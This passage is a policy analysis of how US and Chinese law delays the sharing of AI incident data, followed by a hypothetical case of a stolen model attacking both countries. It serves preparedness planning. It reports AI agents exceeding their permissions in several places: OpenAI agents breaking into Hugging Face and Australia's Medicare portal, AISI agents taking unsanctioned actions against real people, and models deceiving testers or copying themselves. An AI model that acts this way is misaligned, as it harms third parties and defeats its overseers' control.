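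These definitions don't help an engineer much. A national standard on classifying data, in force since October 2024, has more specific examples, and several of them could come straight from an incident report:

- system layouts and audit logs from critical infrastructure
- undisclosed methods of attack
- undisclosed major software flaws
- source code and test reports for technology whose export China restricts

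By this standard, the logs of an AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company would probably be important data, but a list of the internet addresses the agent used probably would not.

In March 2024 the CAC, the main regulator of data exports, eased the rules on important data for exporters. A company does not have to declare data as important if officials have neither told it that the data are important nor published a description that covers them, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024). Officials will hardly ever have decided whether the logs of a new incident are important, so on a literal reading the company may treat them as ordinary data. The regulator could still tell the company later the same day that they are important.

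### The CAC security assessment

Important data need a CAC security assessment before they leave China. Personal information may need one too, depending on how many people it concerns and who holds it. Hunton's *New era of regulation for cross-border transfers in China* says the system focuses on important data and on operators of critical information infrastructure, such as the networks of power companies, banks and telecoms carriers.

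| Data to be exported | Critical infrastructure operator | Any other company |
|---|---|---|
| Important data | Assessment | Assessment |
| Sensitive personal information, such as health records | Assessment | Assessment from 10,000 people; below that, a standard contract or certification |
| Other personal information | Assessment | Assessment from 1 million people; standard contract or certification from 100,000; nothing below that |

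The company counts everyone whose data it has exported since 1 January of that year. Sensitive information has no minimum threshold, so exporting even one chatbot transcript in which a user describes an illness requires at least a contract, unless an exemption applies.

The assessment has three stages:

1. The company writes its own risk assessment and applies through the provincial CAC, which has five working days to check that the application is complete.
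2. The national CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the application.
3. It then has 45 working days to assess the transfer, and can take longer if the case is complicated or needs more documents.

That adds up to 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks, without any extension. The CAC approves most applications. By March 2025 it had completed 298 assessments. Of these, 44 involved important data, and it refused seven of them. These were mostly planned business transfers, though, and companies with little chance of approval may not have applied.

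The standard contract is much faster, because the company can start sending data as soon as the contract takes effect and then has ten working days to file the contract with the provincial CAC. But the company must first assess the privacy risks, and the foreign recipient must sign the CAC's fixed text and accept the CAC's supervision. An American hospital's lawyers are unlikely to agree to those terms quickly.

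### The exemption for emergencies

The 2024 rules also contain an exemption that could apply to AI incidents. According to CMS's *Navigating China's new data export regulations*, a company may export personal information without any of these procedures if the transfer is necessary in an emergency to protect a person's life, health or property. The exemption has no volume limit, and the company doesn't have to apply for it. Because it covers property, it could apply when an AI agent is emptying people's bank accounts, whereas the emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act would not. But it protects only natural persons, so an attack in which only a company loses money may not qualify.

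The exemption covers only personal information, and the rules expressly exclude important data. If the power company's logs are important data, they need an assessment even when lives are at stake.

The emergency exemption probably does not remove the need for separate approval to give data to foreign authorities. Conventus Law's *New rules on data export are implemented* lists the security assessment, the standard contract and the certification as the requirements an exempt company may skip. It does not list the approvals under Article 36 of the DSL and Article 41 of the PIPL. The CAC could not easily have waived those, because it wrote the exemption in a departmental regulation, which ranks below a statute. A company could reasonably argue that the CAC, as one of the likely approvers, should approve quickly because it has already accepted that emergencies justify exports, but the company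 would probably still need the approval.

Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its agent has copied 300 patients' records from a hospital in Ohio and may be altering their prescriptions. Under the exemption, the developer can send the patients' names to the hospital's engineers immediately, but it needs approval to send them to the FBI.

### Undisclosed software flaws

China has had special rules on software flaws since 1 September 2021. They bind hardware and software makers, network operators, and the people and platforms that look for flaws, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. The CAC coordinates supervision, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does most of the daily work, as Duan and Xie of the law firm Han Kun explain.

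A company that makes a product must report a flaw in it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. Yin and colleagues say this deadline also applies to network operators, although the legal article that sets it is addressed to makers. A large AI developer is usually both, so the difference would seldom affect it.

Hi-Network's *China's new vulnerability disclosure rules go into effect* reports that the rules also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. For example, if an AI agent entered hospitals in Chengdu and Chicago through the same undisclosed flaw in a German company's software, an engineer in Chengdu could legally describe the flaw to the German company, but not to the Chicago hospital or the American security firm trying to remove the agent. American export rules take nearly the opposite approach and exclude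 from their controls know-how that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident.

The ban might not cover a private warning to a fellow victim, because it appears in an article about people who publish flaws through websites, conferences and competitions. But relying on this reading would be risky. It would be safer to tell Chicago to disconnect the German software without explaining why, although even that might give a skilled reader a good idea of where to look for the flaw.

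#### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

In the best-known case under these rules, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a very serious flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. Apache maintains Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software uses. Apache counted as the maker, so the ban did not apply. But the industry ministry learned of the flaw only on 9 December, from somebody else, and it suspended Alibaba's cloud business for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information.

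The suspension was a mild penalty for a company of Alibaba's size. Other Chinese companies probably concluded that they should tell the ministry first.

#### Where the reports go

Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the industry ministry's system shares flaws with other bodies, including some connected with the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers could use the flaws before the software's maker fixes them. There is little public proof that this has happened with a particular flaw, but the suspicion affects what foreigners will send to China. In 2025, after hackers whom Microsoft linked to China attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft investigated whether its early-warning programme for security companies had leaked. It then stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government,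 including China.

An American company that describes an unrepaired flaw to a Chinese colleague during an AI incident should therefore expect the Chinese government to learn of it within two days. This may be acceptable if the agent is already using the flaw against thousands of victims, but the risk outweighs the benefit if only a few people know about the flaw.

### State secrets, work secrets and espionage

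Most of an AI company's own logs are not state secrets. China's State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, covers matters that officials have classified at one of three levels, including some in science and technology. Sending classified information abroad for any purpose requires approval under separate rules.

The revision, in force since 1 May 2024, added "work secrets". This category covers information that a state body or similar organisation produces or obtains in its work, and that is not a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if it leaked. Almost any embarrassing incident would qualify. The law requires organisations to protect work secrets and leaves the details to other rules. The provision is aimed at public bodies, so it affects an engineer at a state laboratory or public hospital more than one at a private start-up.

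China's criminal law punishes anyone who illegally provides state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign organisation or person, usually with five to ten years in prison. The maximum is five years in less serious cases and life imprisonment or death in the most serious. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. Sending a document with no secrecy stamp can therefore be a crime if the sender knew or should have known that it concerned those interests.

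In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a database on Chinese oil wells. His supporters said that officials had classified the database only after the sale.

A revision of the Counter-Espionage Law that took effect on 1 July 2023 similarly widened the definition of espionage to include illegally providing foreigners with "other documents, data, materials or items" that concern national security and interests. If the conduct falls short of a crime, the state security authorities can detain the person for up to 15 days and fine them.

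#### An engineer phones a colleague abroad

These laws do not prohibit a Chinese engineer from phoning a friend at an American AI company. If she says that her company's agent has escaped and gives the internet addresses it is using, she is very unlikely to commit an offence, provided her employer agrees and nobody has classified the matter. The call becomes riskier if she learned part of the story from an official, or if she mentions that the agent got into the network of a provincial government or a military supplier, because that could easily concern national security. The word "illegally" in both laws gives her some protection, but she can't be sure how a court would interpret it.

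Her friend's job also matters, because a call to someone at a US intelligence agency would look like espionage even if she talked only about patching software. Many American security experts have worked for such an agency.

Few engineers have read these laws closely, so a general sense of official caution may influence them more than the laws' wording. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Someone given that advice will probably ask a manager before calling a US counterpart about an incident, and the manager will probably ask a lawyer.

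### The duty to report incidents to the government

The CAC's incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, require every network operator in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents. This includes foreign companies there, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Operators must report any incident rated "relatively major", the third most severe of four levels, or higher. An incident is relatively major if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan.

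The deadlines are much shorter than those for any Chinese export approval. Mayer Brown's *China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures come into effect* (2025) sets out those in the first and last rows of this table:

| Who has the incident | First report | Next step, for the two highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operator | To its industry regulator and the police, within 1 hour | To the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes |
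| Central government body or an organisation it runs | To its own ministry's cyber office, within 2 hours | To the national CAC, within 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | To the provincial CAC, within 4 hours | To the national CAC, within 1 hour |

A private AI developer would normally be in the last row, so the national CAC should hear about a major incident within five hours. The report covers what happened, the damage and the company's response. It also covers the likely cause and any clues to the attacker, but the company can supply these later if it doesn't know them yet. The company must submit a full report within 30 days after it has dealt with the incident.

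So the Chinese government receives, on the same day, an initial version of much of the information an American investigator would request. The measures don't forbid the company from warning others, but other laws restrict what it can send. The company may send an American victim a bare warning at once, but not details of the undisclosed flaw, and it may have to wait 11 weeks or more to send important data.

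Reporting an incident to the government can also give a company new secrets to protect. If a CAC official tells the company's engineer that the same agent has appeared in two ministries, that information may be a work secret or a state secret, and the engineer can no longer discuss the incident as freely as before. A company that wants to warn foreigners should therefore keep a record of what it found on its own, apart from anything officials told it. Incidents that already involve state secrets follow separate reporting rules, according to CBL Translations' English version of the measures.

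#### Incidents that the measures may miss

Beijing is less certain to receive an early report of an AI incident than of ordinary hacking. Under the measures, an event counts as an incident only if it harms networks, information systems or the data and business applications in them, and has negative effects on "the nation, society, and economy" (DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025)). A case in which a model deceived its testers, or tried to copy itself and failed, would probably not qualify, because it would not have harmed a network.

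It is also unclear whether damage abroad counts. The classification guide mostly covers harm to China, such as harm to Chinese citizens' data and Chinese infrastructure. If a Chinese company's AI agent attacked only American hospitals, the company could argue that it had nothing to report, even though this is the kind of incident Washington would most want Beijing to know about.

AI-specific law fills little of this gap. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and improving the monitoring of AI risks, but it does not require companies to report AI incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer such services to the public in China to tell the authorities when they find illegal content or catch a user breaking the law. The rules set no deadline in hours, and they are about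 what users do with a model rather than what a model does by itself.

### Exports of AI technology

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies works somewhat like the US control list. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. AI has been in the catalogue since August 2020, when the government added items such as speech recognition and personalised recommendation. The listing of personalised recommendation gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

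Obtaining an ordinary licence is slow. The Ministry of Commerce has 30 working days to review the technology, and the exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign side without the ministry's preliminary consent. Once the contract is signed, the ministry has another 15 working days. The procedure is designed for sales, and it is unclear what contract a company would submit to share technology in an emergency phone call.

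#### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after the two countries agreed on the incident channel, China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) gives the ministry's explanation, and 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) sets out many of the thresholds. These are the entries most likely to matter in an incident:

| Technology | Proposed status |
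|---|---|
| Models trained on China's core data | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Models trained on important data | Restricted |
| Core technology of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten | Restricted |
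| Agents that can plan 20 or more steps, work in groups of 60 or more, or use 200 or more tools, with set levels of accuracy | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted |

The fifth entry sets its limit by parameters, which are essentially a model's weights, so it covers the largest systems. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above the limit. Models trained on core or important data are covered whatever their size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), an article from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

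The malicious-code entry is the hardest to reconcile with sharing incident data. The ministry wants to keep such technology from non-state groups that might attack critical systems, one of the dangers the incident channel is also meant to address. But suppose a Chinese agent rewrites its own attack program every few minutes to get past antivirus software. American defenders would want to know how it does this so they could stop it. That explanation could count as prohibited technology, for which no licence is available. Sharing file fingerprints and copies of the finished attack program is easier to justify, because they reveal the result rather than the method.

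#### What the draft leaves free

The draft is milder on models in general than its newspaper nickname, the "AI ban", suggests. The ministry counts an export only when restricted technology moves from China to another country, so using a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another) does not count. A Chinese company could therefore let American investigators query a copy of the faulty model on a server in Shanghai. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of remote access in its June letter to Anthropic.

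Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is outside the draft too. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that companies would get an automatic licence for future open releases. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, are already on the internet, so anyone investigating an incident with the model can download them. 南风窗 contrasts it with Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0, which has no such exemption.

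Automatic licences would also cover work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. The ministry's explanation adds public health emergencies and humanitarian rescue, but in the part about biomedicine. The list for AI includes no emergencies. An official who interpreted "public health emergency" broadly might include an AI attack on hospitals, though the drafters were evidently thinking of gene therapies and pathogens.

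#### Registration since 16 October

The draft is not yet law, but part of the Ministry of Commerce's announcement (商务部, 2026) took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, the announcement requires exporters of the listed technologies to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of the technology's owner. They must name the recipient, the technology, its purpose and the expected price.

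An engineer who explains to an American victim why an agent failed does none of these things, so she probably doesn't have to register. But the ministry can demand registration in other cases by sending a notice. The notice resembles the American "is informed" letter, except that it requires the recipient to file a form rather than get a licence.

Registration seems to be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) summarises an article by a state-affiliated account, which reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and had gone on to release models openly and license them abroad. The account was defending the policy, and officials had good reason to process its first two famous applicants quickly, so a small laboratory might wait longer.

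Individuals also have reason to be careful. A State Council decree on entry and exit, in force since 15 September 2026, has a provision on Chinese citizens who violate export-control or technology rules, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). An engineer who emails restricted technical information by mistake may therefore be risking her freedom to travel.

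The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a source told Reuters China might finish the catalogue before 2027 and publish guidance later. If so, companies will at first have to apply the new thresholds without official guidance.

#### Reports about the most capable models

China may adopt stricter controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) says the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but stresses that nothing had been decided.

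The October draft takes a middle position. It restricts transfers of the technology behind the most capable models but leaves foreigners free to use those models online. China could still close off that access later.

If it did, American investigators could no longer query a faulty model remotely and would depend on whatever the developer or Beijing chose to tell them. A model kept in its home country could still cause accidents abroad. The OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare portal did so during an internal exercise.

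## One incident followed through both countries' laws

In this hypothetical incident, a stolen American model attacks both countries from a Chinese cloud. Nearly every law covered so far applies to some part of the case. The model's developer could legally send the most useful warning within an hour, but sharing some of the evidence could take three months.

### The hypothetical case

At 9 a.m. Washington time on Monday 7 December 2026, an American AI developer learns that somebody has stolen one of its models and is running it on rented servers in China, where it is 10 p.m. The stolen copy controls a group of agents that have broken into a hospital chain in Texas and a water company in Zhejiang province, and people could be hurt in both places.

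The US side holds all seven kinds of incident data. The developer can write a warning and has the servers' internet addresses and a fingerprint of the stolen file. It has traced the theft to hijacked customer accounts, and its transcripts from those accounts identify 150,000 Americans. It knows which unrepaired flaw in a remote-access program lets the agents in. It also has the model's technical details and weights. An American intelligence agency has intercepted a message that suggests who the thief is.

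The Chinese cloud company has the servers' logs, the identity of the customer who rented the servers, and a disk image, an exact copy of everything stored on them. The image contains the model, the attack tools, and files the agents stole from both victims, including a plan of the water company's control network.

In this example, the cloud company is private, honest and on neither the Entity List nor OFAC's sanctions list. If it were on either list, the developer could lawfully send it much less.

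### The permission each item needs

In this table, the American items go directly to the cloud company. The Chinese items go to the developer, except in the last row, where they go to the FBI.

| Item | Main law | Who can permit it | Shortest lawful time | Time limit for a decision | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare warning | None forbids it | Nobody needs to | At once | Not needed | Not known |
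| 2. Server addresses, file fingerprint | None forbids it | Nobody needs to | At once | Not needed | Not known |
| 3. Transcripts | Stored Communications Act | Each user, but no official | At once for users who consent | No deadline | Not known |
| 4. Unrepaired flaw | EAR, which exclude know-how for incident response | Nobody needs to | At once | Not needed | Not known |
| 5. Technical details of the model | EAR | BIS, for controlled parts | At once for uncontrolled parts | 90 days, but the clock can stop | About 40 days |
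| 6. Model weights | EAR | BIS | The day BIS grants a licence | 90 days, but the clock can stop | About 40 days |
| 7. Intelligence on the thief | Classification rules | The president or the head of the agency that owns it | The same day | No deadline | Not public |
| 8. Server logs | DSL and CAC export rules | CAC, if they are important data | At once if they are not | 57 working days, or longer if complicated | Not published |
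| 9. Customer's identity | PIPL | Nobody needs to, for one person's ordinary details | At once | Not needed | Not known |
| 10. Disk image | DSL, CAC export rules and rules on software flaws | CAC, except for the flaw | The day the CAC approves, if the flaw is public by then | 57 working days, or longer if complicated | Not published |
| Items 8 to 10, sent to the FBI | 2018 judicial assistance law, DSL and PIPL | Ministry of Justice review office | The day it approves | 60 days, or longer if complicated; no deadline outside criminal cases | Not published |

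The 40 days is BIS's average for all countries, and a licence to send a powerful model's weights to China would probably take much longer, if BIS granted it at all. But nobody needs to send the weights, because the cloud company already has a copy on its servers.

The time limits are maximums, so BIS could grant a licence and the CAC could finish an assessment within a day. The only compulsory wait that could apply here is the 30 days' notice under the Wolf Amendment, which the US government can avoid by leaving NASA and OSTP out of the response.

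The transcripts are the only American item that no official can authorize the cloud company to send. Protecting the developer's property might justify sending the thief's own messages, but it would hardly justify sending the private conversations of 150,000 other people. The company may send their login times and internet addresses, which are more useful for tracing the thief. The file is large enough to meet the threshold in the Justice Department's bulk data rule, but the rule doesn't cover unpaid transfers.

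The developer may describe the software flaw to the cloud company, but if the company then finds traces of the same flaw in its logs, Chinese rules may forbid it to send a description back. Unless the program's maker passes the details on, the developer has to wait for this part of the evidence until the flaw is public.

### If the companies act alone

In the first hour, the developer can do three things at once. An engineer sends the cloud company a warning with the server addresses and the file fingerprint, a lawyer checks the company's name against the Entity List and OFAC's list, and somebody else calls the FBI. Only the more detailed technical material has to wait for the lawyer's check.

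The cloud company can then cut the servers off from the internet and copy the disks afterwards. None of the laws covered so far requires it to ask an official before disconnecting a customer, so in the best case the attack stops within an hour or two.

That would take some luck, because the warning reaches a night-shift worker in China as an email in English from a stranger who wants a paying customer disconnected. A fraudster or a business rival might send the same email. The worker could verify the warning with the fingerprint if the stolen file were unchanged, but compressing or converting the file changes its fingerprint. If the thief has done either, the worker would have to check what the servers are doing, and might well wait for a manager. A reasonable guess is that the company disconnects the servers between three and 24 hours after the warning.

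By then the Chinese government probably knows about the attack, because the water company must report a serious incident within hours of discovering it. The cloud company may have to report too, although it could argue that its network is working normally and only its customer is misbehaving.

Disconnecting the servers may not end the incident, because the agents could have copied the model elsewhere. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from removing it, and warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices. For the rest of the first day, the developer will therefore mostly want to know which other machines the servers contacted. A list of those machines' internet addresses is probably not important data, so the cloud company could send it without an assessment.

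The full logs are harder to classify. They could count as important data because they may show how the agents moved through the water company's network, but nobody has told the cloud company that they do. Its lawyer has to decide, possibly at short notice, whether to treat them as ordinary data.

The developer's call to the FBI makes the choice harder, because the cloud company now has reason to think that its logs will end up in a foreign criminal investigation, and it would need approval to provide them for that purpose. If an FBI agent emails the company directly to ask for the logs, the company has to report the request and wait, so the email could delay the logs.

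Under US law, the developer can give the transcripts to the FBI the same day if it believes the danger to the hospital's patients requires it. It doesn't have to wait for anything in China.

Over the first month, most of the remaining steps depend on applications. If the developer applies to BIS on Tuesday 8 December for a licence to send controlled technical details, an average review would end in mid-January. If the cloud company applies to the CAC on Wednesday to export the disk image, the 57 working days would run into early March because the lunar new year holiday falls in February. An application to volunteer evidence to the FBI could take until February even if the review office accepted it that week.

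If Congress lets the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse on Friday 11 December, the developer's lawyers will also have a new reason to review each list of addresses before the developer sends it.

By 6 January, 30 days after the discovery, the two companies could have exchanged the warning, the addresses, the American description of the flaw and perhaps the customer's name. The FBI would probably still have received nothing from China through official channels. The developer would not have the disk image, so it could not be sure what the thief had done to the model or whether other copies existed.

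### If both leaders order cooperation

A presidential order would make little difference in the first hour, because the news has to go from the developer to the FBI or the Treasury, then to the White House, and then to Beijing, where it is the middle of the night. The developer's email will almost certainly arrive first. This example assumes that both presidents take six hours to understand the problem and tell their governments to help.

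The order makes more difference on the Chinese side, because the rule on foreign authorities binds companies and individuals but not ministries. A ministry can tell the cloud company to disconnect the servers and hand over the logs and the customer's identity. The ministry can then send these to the Treasury itself, so the company no longer has to decide whether the logs are important data or whether the Treasury counts as a law-enforcement body. Someone in the ministry still has to check the logs for state secrets before sending them, which might take a day or two.

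American officials can work in parallel. The president can approve the release of intelligence immediately, although the agency that intercepted the message will want time to write a version that hides the source. The Treasury can send bulk personal data under the exemption for official business, and may be able to use a similar exception for controlled files. BIS can decide on a licence application as soon as it receives one, though in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two weeks to allow the first exceptions to its order on Anthropic's models.

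Any transcripts that Chinese investigators really needed would still have to go through the FBI, because the president can't waive the Stored Communications Act.

Within a week, the ministry could probably send the disk image, or at least let American engineers examine it. This step is the most likely to cause an argument, because the ministry would be holding a working copy of one of America's best models. Washington would want the ministry to delete the copy, but investigators in both countries would want to keep it as evidence. Under the companies' version, the model might have stayed with the cloud company, so the White House could reasonably hesitate before asking for this much help.

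A prosecutor who wanted to use the Chinese logs in an American trial would probably request them again through the 2000 legal assistance agreement so that a court could accept them as evidence, and that request would still take months. The old dispute over the Wolf Amendment could also return if OSTP's engineers joined weeks of technical work with their Chinese counterparts.

### The combined timetable

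Times in this table run from the developer's discovery of the incident unless the table gives another starting point. "Statutory" includes limits in regulations and executive orders, "observed" means a real case or average supports the number, and "assumed" means the number is a guess.

| Step | What it must wait for | Companies alone | Leaders order cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, addresses and fingerprint reach the cloud company | Nothing | 1 hour (assumed) | 1 hour (assumed) |
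| First reports to Chinese authorities | The victim or cloud company noticing a serious incident | 1 to 4 hours after that (statutory) | 1 to 4 hours after that (statutory) |
| Cloud company disconnects the servers | The warning | 3 to 24 hours (assumed) | 3 to 12 hours (assumed) |
| Transcripts reach the FBI | A decision that lives are in danger | 1 day (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
| Developer gets a list of the machines the servers contacted | The warning | 1 to 7 days (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
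| US side gets the full logs | A decision on whether they are important data | 1 to 2 weeks if ordinary (assumed); otherwise up to 57 working days or more (statutory) | 2 days (assumed) |
| FBI gets the customer's identity | Approval from the review office, or a ministry's decision to send it | Up to 60 days or more (statutory) | 2 days (assumed) |
| Chinese side gets controlled technical details | A BIS licence | About 40 days (observed average) | Up to 2 weeks (observed in June 2026, in a different kind of case) |
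| US side gets the disk image | Copying, then checks for important data and the flaw | Up to 57 working days or more (statutory) | 1 week (assumed) |

The companies' column describes what happens if the authorities are fairly cooperative. The DSL does not require Chinese authorities to approve any application, so they could refuse every one.

The leaders' column assumes that reaching an understanding takes six hours and that officials do what the presidents tell them. If it took three days, which seems quite possible when each government suspects the other, almost everything below the third row would happen correspondingly later.

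### Approvals, doubt and caution

Even if everyone involved knew the law perfectly and feared no penalty, the approvals that the law requires would still cause some delay. These approvals don't delay the warning, the addresses or the flaw, but they cause nearly all of the delay to the FBI's request for the customer's identity, because the cloud company cannot lawfully act on it until the review office agrees.

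Uncertainty about which rule applies matters most on the first day. The cloud company's lawyer may need two days to work out whether the logs are important data, and the developer's engineers need time to separate controlled technical details from uncontrolled ones. Many of these questions have no published answer, so a better lawyer might reach a view faster but would probably be no more certain.

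Caution can add even more delay. Suppose that on Wednesday the Chinese lawyer is 80 percent sure the logs are ordinary data. If she allows the transfer and is wrong, the company may be fined or lose its business licence, and she may be fined herself. If she waits, the consequences fall on the Texas hospital. So she informally asks the provincial CAC, which has no deadline for answering such questions. The transfer could then take as long as one that requires approval, even if it requires none.

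The American developer has similar reasons not to report, plus the embarrassment of having lost its model. European regulators have tried to reduce this kind of reluctance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This would help only a little here, because the cloud company mainly fears being punished for the report itself.

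Some delay in sharing incident data has nothing to do with law. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found evidence that they might be the attackers.

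Both companies are American or have large American operations, and neither needed an export licence or Chinese approval to talk to the other. OpenAI still took four days after the public disclosure to see the connection, which the two companies then confirmed quickly. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had left on an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Most of these clues were network indicators or similar data, which an American and a Chinese company could generally exchange without a licence.

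### How fast AI-run intrusions move

The same incident provides the best figure for the speed of an AI-run intrusion. OpenAI found that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in a single small unit of Hugging Face's computing system to having administrative access across several of its server clusters. The main model was an internal OpenAI model trained to be persistent and to work with copies of itself, and the other ran with reduced safeguards. A stolen copy of a model could easily have the same training and reduced safeguards.

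An intrusion that starts when the developer sends its warning at 10 a.m. on Monday could therefore reach the same point before 11 p.m. The warning and the addresses would arrive in time to be useful, but the cloud company might or might not have disconnected the servers by then. The full logs would arrive after the agents had taken control, even with both leaders' help. The average BIS licence takes more than 70 times as long as the intrusion did.

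This comparison somewhat understates the value of the slower steps, because information is still useful after the first 13 hours. The logs could help the hospital remove the agents, and the disk image could help the developer find other copies weeks later. But if sharing information requires an ordinary licence or assessment, defenders can't count on it to stop the first wave.

Thirteen hours is also fairly slow compared with some other recent figures, though these measure different things:

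- An attacker with an AI hacking platform planted remote-control programs on three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft could not tell how the attacker and the AI had divided the work.
- A human attacker used AI agents to get into a company's network in under 10 hours, work that would usually take people about two weeks, as SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports.
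- Criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to another, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). That average covers criminal intrusions of all kinds, with or without AI.

Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers have carried out the first cyberattack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google's findings do not include a time for each break-in.

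Defenders can also act quickly when they control the machines. On 28 July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test. AISI found that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI could stop its own test, whereas the developer in the hypothetical case has to persuade a foreign company to act.

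### Exercises and studies of AI emergencies

No published exercise or study appears to have measured how long the law would delay the sharing of incident data between the United States and China. This is a little surprising, because officials and researchers have practised for AI emergencies many times. RAND, an American research organisation, ran 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven.

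The US cybersecurity agency held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours working through how their organisations would share information during a simulated attack involving an AI system. The exercise tested sharing between developers and the US government, but not between the US and Chinese governments. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a scenario closer to the hypothetical case, which combined a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference.

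Most studies deal with earlier or more technical problems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends more information sharing and closer international coordination, but its main recommendations do not cover the laws that restrict sharing. Gruetzemacher also thinks that containing AI systems spread across borders will require either coordination or action inside other countries without their consent, but leaves the geopolitics to others.

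The closest thing to a study of legal delay comes from the UK, where a think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies and direct what they do, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. Such powers would help a government get logs from a domestic developer, but they would not help the US government get a disk image from a cloud company in China.

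*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant results, which come from four sessions of a game that RAND ran in 2025. The players, who included current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. One week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

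If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both, so in every session they asked for faster ways to identify the attacker. They also said the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing.

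In the hypothetical case, that owner is a Chinese company. American officials would see an attack on Texas hospitals coming from servers in China. The logs and the customer's identity would be the best evidence that the Chinese government was not behind it, but they would reach Washington within days only if both leaders had already decided to cooperate. If Trump wanted the evidence before he gave the order, he might have to wait until February.

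## Permissions and agreements that could be settled before a crisis

Before a crisis, officials could remove many of the legal delays in sharing AI incident data without waiting for either legislature to act. The main exception is American users' private messages, because only Congress can let companies send those directly to the Chinese government in an emergency. Companies and governments could still withhold their data, since these remedies would only permit sharing.

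| Remedy | Who must act | What it would free or speed up | What would stay blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alert form | Officials in both countries | Legal checks on warnings and network indicators | Anything that doesn't fit on the form |
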